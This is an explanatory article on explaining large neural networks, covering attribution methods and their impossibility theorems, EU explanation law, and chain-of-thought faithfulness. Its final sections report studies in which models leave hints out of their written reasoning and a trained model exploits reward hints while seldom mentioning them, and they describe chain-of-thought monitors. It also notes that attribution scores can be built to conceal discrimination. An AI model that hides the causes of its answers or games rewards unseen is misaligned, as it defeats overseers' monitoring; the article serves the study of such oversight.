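# How Far Large Neural Networks Can Be Explained, and How Much True Information They Retain

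## What would it take to explain a decision of a large neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple operations. What it computes depends on its parameters, which are numbers that an automatic training procedure sets. A large network has billions or trillions of them. The best-known large networks are language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Interpretability researchers try to work out why such a network gives one output rather than another. Other researchers measure how much of its training data a network retains, in what form, and how much of the retained information is correct. Both tasks are difficult because no person chose the parameters, and reading them reveals very little.

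### How a language model produces an answer

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. It then looks up each token in a table of parameters and replaces it with the list of numbers stored there, which is often several thousand numbers long.

The lists then pass through a stack of layers, dozens in a large model. In the usual design, the transformer, each layer begins with attention, which moves information between positions in the text. For each token, the model computes a weight for every earlier token, uses those weights to mix what the earlier positions hold, and adds the result to the token's list. In "the bank refused the loan because it was too large", attention can carry information from "loan" to the position of "it". The neurons come after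 attention and work on each position separately. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a parameter, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the total, for example replacing a negative total with zero. With inputs 2 and 3 and parameters 0.5 and −0.2, the neuron computes 1.0 − 0.6 and outputs 0.4. That 0.4 is an activation, a term for any number the network computes while processing a particular input. Unlike parameters, activations change from one input to the next.

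After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into a score z_i for each token i in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of token i is e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all tokens j, so the probabilities are all positive and add up to one. A program outside the network picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next token.

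The parameters start out random. In training, the model receives snippets of text and outputs probabilities for what comes next. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right continuation slightly more likely. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* says this process repeats trillions of times, and compares the researchers to gardeners, who water and weed but do not design the plant. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, similarly writes in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that developers set the conditions for growth, but the structure that emerges is hard to predict or explain.

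### Why the parameters are not an explanation

Anyone with a copy of the model can read every parameter, record every activation and repeat a run exactly. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares this to being a physicist who could measure and move each atom at will. Few sciences have this much access to what they study, but having it does not mean that we understand the model.

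To produce one token, a large neural network performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter in use. A model that uses 100 billion parameters therefore performs about 200 billion operations, and a reader who checked one every second would need about 6,300 years to finish. The reader would understand each step and know that the output was, for example, "refuse", but would still have no reason for it that fits on a page.

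The reader lacks a higher-level account. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe this gap using the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that reaches it, and the physical implementation of that algorithm. Researchers know essentially everything about a neural network's implementation, which is matrix multiplication on particular chips. They mostly don't know the algorithm, meaning which quantities the network works out, in what order, and how it combines them. A good explanation in this sense compresses many observations into a few words by using the regularities in them. Compression alone isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

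Training does not favour tidy algorithms either. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have found models that follow different procedures for slight variations of one task, and models with several independent groups of components that all do the same job. In some experiments, when researchers switched off one part of a model, other parts changed their behaviour and took over its function. It is also hard to tell what each part does, because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. The usual hypothesis, called superposition, is that networks represent more properties of the input than they have neurons.

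### Explaining from outside and from inside

A post-hoc explanation of a decision is produced by a separate procedure after training, usually from inputs and outputs alone. For example, an analyst might delete one sentence of the input at a time and measure how the output probability changes. This works even if the model's parameters are secret. A mechanistic explanation describes the internal parts and steps that cause the decision. To find one, researchers record and alter activations. For instance, they can run the model on one text, copy the activations of certain components, and insert them while the model processes another text. If the answer changes to fit the first text, those components carried something that the answer depended on.

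Many studies also use a probe, a simple classifier that reads one property from a network's activations. For example, a researcher might run 10,000 loan applications through a model, half of them with a missed payment on record, and save the activations at some layer. The researcher then fits a weighted sum of those activations that separates the two halves, and tests it on new applications. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about missed payments, but that information may have no influence on the network's output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore count the presence of such information as only one of three conditions that activations must meet to represent a property.

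### Four tests for an explanation

Suppose a bank gives a language model the text of a customer's application, which lists an income of €30,000, debts of €12,000, a missed payment two years ago and an address. The model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.80 and "approve" 0.20, and the bank tells the customer that the debts are too high for the income. Four tests apply to this explanation and to any more technical explanation of the same decision.

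*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network actually computes. The bank's sentence is unfaithful if the network derived a risk from the customer's address and the debts made no difference, even if the stated reason sounds sensible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two standards that researchers often treat as one. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful, a stricter standard, if its intermediate values also closely match the model's activations layer by layer over some range of inputs. If all the heavily indebted customers in a sample live in the same district, a rule about debt and a rule about addresses give the same answer for each of them, and only the stricter standard can distinguish the rules. A sentence to a customer has no layer-by-layer values to compare, so in practice a researcher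 can only check whether the quantity it names exists inside the network and affects the answer.

An explanation also has to be *complete enough*. Suppose that deleting the debts from the application lowers the probability of refusal from 0.80 to 0.65, and that deleting the missed payment as well lowers it to 0.35. The bank's sentence is true, because the debts did count, but it omits the missed payment, which would probably have led to a refusal even without the debts. Only the whole computation is fully complete. How much is enough depends on the use. The customer needs to know what would have changed the outcome, whereas an inspector looking for discrimination also needs to know whether the address affected the decision.

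*Intelligibility* conflicts with completeness. A printout of all 200 billion operations would be faithful and complete, but nobody could read it. Shortening an explanation makes it easier to follow but leaves something out. What counts as readable also differs between a customer and an engineer.

The remaining test is whether the explanation correctly *predicts* what the network does on changed inputs. The bank's sentence implies that a customer who clears the debts will get the loan. This is wrong on the figures above, because the probability of refusal without the debts is still 0.65. Much of the test's appeal is that anyone who can run the model can do it easily. But a rule that only imitates the network's outputs may pass as long as the changed inputs resemble the old ones. An accurate explanation of one run can also fail to predict the next, if a small change in the application makes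 the network use a different procedure.

Amodei writes that the law requires mortgage decisions to be explainable, so the opacity of these models is a legal barrier to using them there. In the leading EU case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice of the European Union held, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), its press release on case C-203/22, that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the firm to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, and it may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. The judgment thus comes close to requiring faithfulness, intelligibility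 and prediction, though it does not require an account of a system's internal parts. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include creditworthiness assessment according to the law firm COBALT. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, and *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the consumer organisation BEUC, concludes that the GDPR takes precedence where both could apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, kept the general application date of 2 August 2026, which covers Article 86, but postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk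 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 therefore formally applies already, but it is doubtful whether a refused borrower can rely on it before the classification rules apply.

### Bits and code length

Researchers measure what a network retains in bits. One bit is the amount of information needed to identify one of two equally likely possibilities, such as the result of a fair coin toss. Ten bits can identify one of 2^10, or 1,024, equally likely possibilities.

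A model that assigns probabilities to texts can also be used to encode each text as a codeword, a string of zeros and ones. A text with probability p gets a codeword of −log2 p bits. If no codeword may form the beginning of another, a codeword of length L uses up a share 2^(−L) of the available strings, and the shares cannot add up to more than one. Probabilities also add up to one, so each text can have a share equal to its probability, and solving 2^(−L) = p gives L = −log2 p. Likely texts therefore get shorter codewords than unlikely ones. When texts occur with the stated probabilities, no other allocation has a shorter average length. The lengths are seldom whole numbers, but arithmetic coding comes within two bits of the formula for an entire text. Because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, the code length of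 the text is the sum of the code lengths of its tokens.

A model with no information about a six-digit customer number gives each of the million possibilities the same probability, so the code length for the right number is −log2(0.000001), or about 19.9 bits. If training on the bank's records raises the probability of the right number to one half, the code length falls to 1 bit. Only the parameters have changed, so the 18.9 bits saved must come from them.

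### Why storage bears on explanation

Information content also limits how short an explanation can be. Suppose that the training text recorded whether each of a million past borrowers repaid, and that the network's answers depend on those records. If nearly everyone with debts above 40 per cent of income defaulted, about one line can summarise the million outcomes, and that line is a good candidate for an explanation. If the outcomes follow no pattern, no such summary exists. There are 2^1,000,000 possible tables of a million yes-or-no outcomes and fewer than 2^999,990 descriptions shorter than 999,990 bits, so fewer than one table in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. Without a pattern, a general account of how the network treats such borrowers would therefore have to be nearly as long as the table. An analyst could still point to the records that mattered for a single customer,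 if only a few did. But if millions of retained details each shift the probability of refusal slightly, no short list or rule can cover them all.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede in a footnote that models may have memorised certain answers or may rely on collections of faulty heuristics. Their central conjecture, the principle of explanatory optimism, is that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise to new inputs. They argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without this principle. Even if the conjecture is true, it covers only the part of a network that generalises. How much lies outside that part depends on how many bits the parameters can hold and on what training has stored in them.

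## Do scores for each input show why a network decided as it did?

Many post-hoc explanations use attribution methods, which give each part of the input a score. For the bank's refusal, such a method might score the debts 0.25 and the missed payment 0.20, and the customer would probably conclude that the debts were the main reason. A score's meaning depends on how the method computes it.

### How the methods compute scores

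A *gradient map* scores each input by the rate at which the output changes when that input changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. If S is the network's score for the answer "refuse" and x_i is one input, the rate is the partial derivative ∂S/∂x_i. For S = 3x_1 − 2x_2, the rates are 3 and −2 for all inputs, but in a neural network they usually differ from one example to the next. In a photograph, each pixel gets a rate, and a picture showing these rates as brightness is called a saliency map.

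Gradients can miss causes. Suppose that S rises with a customer's debts until they reach 40 per cent of income, and stays level above that. At 60 per cent the gradient is zero, even though the debts are the reason why S is high. A later method, integrated gradients, deals with this by choosing a baseline x̄ that stands for the absence of the input, such as a black image or debts of zero. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input x, and multiplies the average by the distance:

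IG_i = (x_i − x̄_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x_i dα

These scores add up to S(x) − S(x̄), the whole difference between the output and the baseline output.

*LIME* fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. An analyst makes altered copies of the loan application, for example by deleting random sentences, runs the network on each copy and records the probability of refusal. LIME then finds the weighted sum w_0 + w_1z_1 + … + w_nz_n that best matches the recorded probabilities, where z_i is 1 if the copy still contains sentence i and 0 if it doesn't. Copies that resemble the original count for more. The weight w_i is the score of sentence i. The scores depend on how the analyst alters the input and on how much less the analyst counts copies that resemble it less.

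*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Let N be the set of all n inputs, and let v(T) be the network's output when only the inputs in a set T are present. The score of input i is

φ_i = Σ_{T ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

The first bracket is the probability that exactly the inputs in T come before input i if all inputs arrive in a random order. The second bracket is the change in the output when i joins the inputs in T. The Shapley value of an input is therefore the average change in the output when that input arrives, over all possible orders.

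In the loan example, the probability of refusal was 0.80 with the full text, 0.65 without the debts and 0.35 without both the debts and the missed payment. Suppose it is 0.70 when only the missed payment is removed. Adding the debts first raises the probability by 0.35, from 0.35 to 0.70, and adding them after the missed payment raises it by 0.15, from 0.65 to 0.80. The score for the debts is the average of these two increases, 0.25. The same calculation gives the missed payment 0.20, and the two scores add up to 0.45, the difference between 0.80 and 0.35. But a customer who clears the debts lowers the probability of refusal by only 0.15, which is less than the debts' score of 0.25.

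The most widely used version, SHAP, usually fills in absent inputs with values from other examples in the data and averages the results. Thirty inputs have more than a billion subsets, so the software normally estimates the sum from a sample of them.

### One explanation for two functions

Two functions each take inputs A and B, which can each be 0 or 1. The baseline is 0, which means that the input is absent.

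| Inputs present | Output of "A and B" | Output of "A or B" |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| only A | 0 | 1 |
| only B | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The functions "A and B" and "A or B" both output 1 for the input (1,1). In "A and B", A raises the output by 0 if it is added first and by 1 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0.5. In "A or B", A raises the output by 1 if it is added first and by 0 if it is added second, so its value is again 0.5. By symmetry, B also gets 0.5 in both functions. But removing A from (1,1) lowers the output of "A and B" to 0, while the output of "A or B" stays at 1.

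If A stands for high debts and B for a missed payment, the first bank refuses customers who have both and the second refuses customers who have either. A customer with both problems who clears the debts gets a loan from the first bank but not from the second. Yet both banks would have given that customer the same scores to explain the original refusal. The scores are correct, but they fail the test of predicting what happens when the input changes.

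Not all other methods share this failure. We can write "A and B" as AB and "A or B" as A + B − AB, which agree with the table and also accept values between 0 and 1. At (1,1), the gradients are 1 and 1 for "A and B" and 0 and 0 for "A or B", so a gradient map distinguishes the functions. But it gives neither input of "A or B" any credit for the output of 1. Integrated gradients gives 0.5 to every input in both functions, so it credits the inputs but doesn't distinguish the functions. LIME's scores depend on how it weights the rows of the table. If all four rows count equally, LIME also gives 0.5 throughout. If only (1,1) and the two rows with one input set to 0 count, it gives the same scores as the gradient.

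### Randomised networks and conflicting scores

Saliency maps often look convincing, since a map for a photograph of a bird tends to show a bird. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests that do not rely on this impression. In the first, they replaced the parameters of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and recomputed the maps at each stage. This erases what the network learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change. In the second, they compared the maps of a properly trained network with those of a network trained on images with shuffled labels until it reproduced more than 95 per cent of those labels, which it could do only by memorising them.

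Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests, as did GradCAM, which scores regions of an image using the gradient at a late layer. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of plain gradients that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map however many layers were random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines and needs no training. With integrated gradients, the bird remained visible in the map after several layers had become random, but the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately when the signs of the scores were included.

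*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that whether a method passes the tests depends on the task. On images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the tests. A failure still shows that a map can ignore the network's parameters on some tasks. Passing is weaker evidence, because a map can change with the parameters and still highlight the wrong pixels, and researchers seldom know which pixels are right.

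Two methods can also give conflicting explanations of the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed data scientists who used these methods. Of the 25 interviewed, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One described a loan denial in which one method scored a bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal and another scored it as a reason against. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement across several kinds of model and data. In another study, with 24 data scientists, 86 per cent of responses described either an arbitrary rule for settling these conflicts, such as trusting a favourite method, or no rule at all.

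The methods disagree partly because they are defined differently. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) showed that eight popular methods, including LIME, integrated gradients and a version of SHAP, all fit a simple function to the network's behaviour around an input, but differ in which surrounding inputs they use and how they measure the error of the fit. For "A or B", a gradient of 0 and a Shapley value of 0.5 are both correct, because the gradient describes a tiny change at (1,1) and the Shapley value averages over changes that start from the baseline. A user who doesn't know this has no reason to prefer either number.

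### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the failure in the and/or example is general. Their theorem covers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions that each take a single input, each input's score depends only on that input's function.

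The user in the theorem wants to know how the output depends on one input within a certain distance of its present value, for example whether a slightly higher income makes approval more likely. The user must decide from the scores alone between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling. The theorem assumes that the input can vary over this range and that the baseline includes some values outside it. If the baseline is the training data, a single example outside the range is normally enough. The theorem also assumes that the model could be any function that behaves in one of the two ways inside the range and consists of straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

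A model that depends only on income illustrates the main idea of the proof. Completeness and linearity require income's score to equal the model's output at the customer's income minus its average output over the baseline. That average includes incomes far from the customer's, so changing the function at those incomes can give income any score without changing the function near the customer. For example, suppose the baseline is €0 and the customer earns €30,000. In one model, the probability of approval rises steadily from 0.2 at €0 to 0.6 at €30,000 and keeps rising. In another, it starts at 0.2, peaks at €25,000, falls to 0.6 at €30,000 and keeps falling. Income scores 0.4 in both models, but a small raise improves the customer's chance of approval only in the first.

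In the worst case, therefore, no rule for reading the scores does better than a coin toss. The probability of recognising the first behaviour and the probability of recognising the second, each for the least favourable model, add up to at most one. A positive score does not guarantee that increasing the input raises the output, and a score of zero does not guarantee that the input is irrelevant. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that drew this kind of conclusion, taking Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results.

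Training may rarely produce the least favourable models, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested the methods on trained networks, ten for each of five tabular datasets and three collections of small images. They measured how well the scores revealed the direction of an input's effect and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The results suggest that the theorem is relevant to trained networks as well as contrived functions, but they do not settle how the methods perform on large models or larger units, because the networks were small and each pixel counted as a separate input.

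Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, study more kinds of explanation and define when a user learns something from one. Suppose a user knows that a function f belongs to some class and knows its output f(x_0) for one input x_0. Let P be the set of functions in the class with that output at x_0, and let E be the subset of P whose members would also receive the same explanation at x_0. The explanation is *informative* if E is less complex than P. They use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit noise. To calculate it, one draws random inputs, labels each +1 or −1 by coin toss, and finds the function in the set that best matches the labels. The complexity is the average quality of the match over many draws.

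For gradients, suppose P is the class of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1, and the inputs come from a distribution with a density, so that a random input almost never coincides with x_0. One can take the function in P that fits the coin-toss labels best and bend it in a tiny region around x_0 until its gradient there equals the reported one. The region can be small enough to avoid all the random inputs, so the altered function fits the labels just as well. E is therefore as complex as P, and the gradient is not informative.

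The same conclusion holds for SHAP on decision trees of unlimited depth, even though SHAP also uses distant inputs. SHAP scores at x_0 depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one value with x_0. A deep tree can fit the coin-toss labels in regions so small that they contain none of these inputs and do not determine the average. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for counterfactual explanations, which give a changed input that would have led to a different decision. These results apply when the explanation gives just one such input and includes no claim about the others.

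These results show that a score at one point is not guaranteed to reveal anything about how an arbitrarily complex function behaves elsewhere. They do not make the score false, since the gradient at x_0 is still the exact rate of change at x_0, and even the uninformative explanations usually exclude some functions. One could also object that the customer only wants to understand one decision. Günther and colleagues reply that every practical method computes its explanation by examining other inputs, and that nobody can judge a method from isolated explanations. They find it hard to imagine that current methods would be appropriate under the AI Act. That conclusion goes further than the mathematics supports, because Article 86 requires an account of the main elements of a decision, which need not allow the reader to predict the system's behaviour in general.

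### When scores do inform

These scores can be informative when the class of functions is restricted. If the network were known to be a weighted sum of its inputs, the gradient and the output at one point would determine it completely, and SHAP and LIME would also recover the weights. Günther and colleagues also prove that SHAP is informative for decision trees of limited depth, and that gradients are informative for functions whose gradients are bounded and cannot change too quickly. Suppose the gradient for one input is 2 and can change by at most 0.5 for each unit the input moves. The gradient then stays between 1.5 and 2.5 for one unit in either direction, so increasing the input within that range must increase the output. The definition of "informative" only separates some information from none, so it leaves open how slowly the gradient must change for an explanation to be useful in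 practice.

A developer can also give a stronger explanation. The rule "All customers with debts above €10,000 and a missed payment are refused" covers a whole region of inputs, so if it is true without exception, it is informative even about a very complex function. A counterfactual explanation is also informative about such functions if it comes with a guarantee that no smaller change would alter the decision. Practical software searches for a nearby input with a different decision, but does not guarantee that the one it finds is the nearest.

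Scores for groups of inputs sometimes help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that one score per input fails even for some very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups instead. In the and/or example, the quantity v(A,B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither) is 1 for "A and B" and −1 for "A or B", so one extra number for the pair distinguishes two functions that the individual scores cannot tell apart. But the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

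Simpler methods can answer narrow questions. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a small enough change to one input, the gradient reliably indicates whether the output is sensitive to it, while SHAP and integrated gradients can fail. For larger changes, they recommend running the model on many changed inputs. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate, enough runs will detect almost every effect above a chosen size. In their example with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs detect, without false alarms, over 90 per cent of the cases in which a 5 per cent change in an input moves the output by more than 1 per cent. The computation needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together.

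### Scores for a large language model

Restricting the class of functions helps little with a large language model, because standard training does not limit how quickly the output can change, and the word "not" can reverse an answer. The gradient also measures the effect of tiny changes to the list of numbers that represents a token, and such a change usually produces a list that matches no token. The customer wants to know the effect of a different income or a missing sentence, which is a much larger change.

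Deleting words avoids this problem but creates others. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues assumes inputs that can take more than a few values, so it does not directly cover methods that treat each word as either present or absent. The and/or example shows that Shapley values can mislead in that case too. A text of 1,000 tokens has 2^1,000 subsets, a number with 302 digits, and most of them are fragments that no applicant would submit. A model may react to the gaps, for instance because an application that omits the applicant's debts looks suspicious.

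Narrow questions are much easier to answer. Suppose that the bank treats the income, the debts, the missed payment and the address as four units. There are 16 ways to keep or delete them, so 16 runs answer every question about deleting these units from this application. The four Shapley values are averages of differences between those 16 results, so they don't show the customer how likely refusal is without the debts, or without both the debts and the missed payment. An explanation that gave those probabilities would be more useful. The bank could also write in debts of €0 instead of deleting the sentence, which is closer to what would happen if the customer paid them off. *CafGa* (2025) presents a tool that lets users choose such groups of words for a language model themselves. The answers from such tests apply only to one application and to the changes somebody thought to try. They also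 require a single number to measure, such as the probability of "refuse", which is harder to find when the model writes a page of advice.

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that LIME and SHAP scores for language models are unstable and give an affected person nothing to contest, because they have no formal relationship to the model's reasoning. This is partly right, since the scores do not describe the model's internal steps. But exact Shapley values are formally related to its outputs, and a customer could contest a decision using a single run of the model with only the address changed. Leonelli also points out that a decision tree cannot replace a language model, and proposes having a readable probabilistic model make the decision instead.

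An inspector looking for discrimination also faces a bank that may have reasons to hide it. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, report that several researchers have built models whose LIME and SHAP scores conceal discrimination. Günther and colleagues explain that SHAP scores depend partly on combinations of inputs that never occur in real data, so a developer can alter the scores by changing the model's output on those combinations, without changing any real decision. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that post-hoc methods cannot certify that a model reasons fairly. An inspector who chooses realistic applications and runs them through the model directly is harder to deceive, although a finite number of runs cannot certify fairness either.

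### Effects on people's predictions and decisions

Even a correct score is useful only if people draw the right conclusions from it, and *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether explanations help users. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two controlled studies in which people judged texts with the help of an AI system. In one, people tried to identify deceptive texts. One group saw the words that LIME had scored as important, another saw similar examples, and a third saw words highlighted at random. All three groups made reliably better decisions. Randomly chosen words contain no information about the model's reasons, so better decisions alone do not show that people understood the model. In the other study, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and the explanations added little to what they could already see.

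Explanations can also make people too trusting. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a study by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants found that people who received explanations were more likely to accept the system's decisions, even wrong ones. In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) attribute some of the difficulty to the strategies people use to reason from scores. They asked people to predict an AI system's decisions on tabular data, with and without scores, and found that only some strategies worked.

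*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) directly tested how well people predict a language model's behavior, using a model's written explanations instead of scores. Twenty-eight people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without an explanation and then with one. With the explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, and their accuracy changed by between −2 and +6 percentage points, depending on the type of question.

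## Does a model's written reasoning explain its answer?

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Companies such as OpenAI train reasoning models to do this by having them attempt many problems and making the chains that led to correct answers more likely. For the bank's loan application, a chain might state that the debts are 40 per cent of income, that the customer missed a payment, and that the risk is therefore high. Unlike an explanation written after the answer, a chain of thought can influence the answer, but it may not accurately record how the model decided.

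### How the text takes part in the computation

A model can carry out only a limited number of successive steps in a single run through its layers. Writing lets it carry out more, because each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next run. For example, once the model has done a division and written the result, "40 per cent", later runs can compare that figure with a threshold without repeating the division.

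Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then had the model answer from the altered text. The answer changed much more often on some tasks than on others. Where it seldom changed, the model apparently did not need the written reasoning.

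Even a chain that the answer depends on can omit the main cause. While the model writes, it can still attend to the whole application, so the address can influence the final answer directly. The address can also influence which reasons the model writes down. For example, it might make the model more likely to write about the missed payment than about the steady income. The sentence about the missed payment then leads to "refuse". That sentence is a real step in the computation, since deleting it would change the decision, but the chain doesn't show that the address led to it. A model can also misdescribe its procedure. Anthropic's researchers found that a model had added two numbers by a different method from the one it described.

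### Tests with hints

Researchers usually can't check a chain of thought against the true causes of an answer, because they don't know those causes. The hint test adds a cause they do know. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, records the answer, and then asks the question again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch. The researcher then counts how many of these cases have a chain that mentions the hint's influence.

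*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) applied an early form of this test to GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In some trials the user suggested an answer, and in others the correct option in every worked example was A. These cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on 13 tasks. The models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers, and only one of the 426 explanations the researchers reviewed mentioned the cue.

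Neither model had been through the later training for reasoning, so Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) repeated the test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. They also corrected for switches that happen by chance. Suppose there are four options, and out of 100 questions the model switches to the hinted option in 40 and to one of the two other new options in 10. Chance would then account for about 5 of the 40 switches. If the model mentions the hint in 10 of the 40 chains, the corrected rate is 10 out of 35, or 29 per cent, instead of 10 out of 40, or 25 per cent.

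On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both rates were lower on a harder set of questions. Written reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rate of mentioning hints at first, but it levelled off at 28 per cent on the easier questions and 20 per cent on the harder ones.

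In another experiment, the researchers trained a model in six environments that rewarded it for choosing a wrong answer marked by a hint. The model learned to exploit the hints in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in five of the six environments it mentioned them in its written reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time.

These results show that the address may have affected an answer even if the chain doesn't mention it. They don't show how often chains omit causes in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the hints. A model can also follow a hint with almost no work, copying option C without writing anything about it. The test therefore covers a kind of influence that a chain is especially likely to omit.

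### When a model has to write its reasoning

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made this objection in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). METR repeated the hint test with hints that the model had to work out before it could use them. When a hint was too complex for the model to use without writing out its reasoning, the chain almost always showed the model working through it. METR concluded that chains are informative about reasoning that is too complex for a single run through the layers.

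Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this into a calculable quantity. They break a network's computation into simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Operations that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time, so the researchers count only the longest sequence in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Opaque serial depth is the length of that sequence between two points that people can read, such as two written tokens. Strictly, it is the smallest such length among all reasonably sized circuits that compute the same function. Nobody knows how to find that minimum for a large network, so the researchers calculate upper bounds.

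For example, a neuron with four inputs has a depth of four. Its four multiplications can happen together and count as one step, adding the products in pairs takes two steps, and replacing a negative total with zero takes one. For Google's Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters, the upper bound on depth is 11,322 + 20 × log2 T, where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum length of about 131,000 tokens, the bound is 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to the bound, but each token the model writes lets it carry a result into another run through all its layers.

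A task that needs more than 11,662 successive steps is impossible unless the model writes something down in between. But the bound doesn't establish which tasks need more steps than that, and this many may be enough for a good deal of reasoning. The argument also assumes that people can understand the written tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect chains of reasoning to remain readable as long as training on human text is the main influence on them, but warn that this could change if companies greatly expand the training that rewards correct answers.

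### An explanation or a warning

The hint tests show that chains do not always fully explain a model's decisions. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) defend the much weaker claim that reading chains helps to detect misbehaviour. They concede that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed, but argue that all other known methods of oversight are imperfect too.

Suppose the bank's model relies on the address in many refusals, but the address appears in only a quarter of the chains for those refusals. Three in four of the affected customers then receive a chain that omits the reason. If the omissions are independent, an inspector who reads ten chains from these refusals still has about a 94 per cent chance (1 − 0.75^10) of finding at least one that includes the address. If the address never appears, reading more chains won't reveal that the model relies on it.

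The inspector needs monitorability, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The monitor is usually another language model, because people can't read millions of chains of reasoning. Guan, Wang and colleagues propose three kinds of test in *Monitoring Monitorability*. *Intervention* tests change the input, as hint tests do, and check whether the monitor can detect the effect. *Process* tests ask the monitor how the model reached its answer. *Outcome-property* tests ask the monitor whether the result has some property, such as a deliberate flaw in a program.

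Their score multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of harmless cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 40 of 50 decisions affected by the address and clears 45 of 50 unaffected decisions scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every decision scores zero because it clears none. The score measures what a reader can detect from the text, so the model can do well without listing everything that influenced it.

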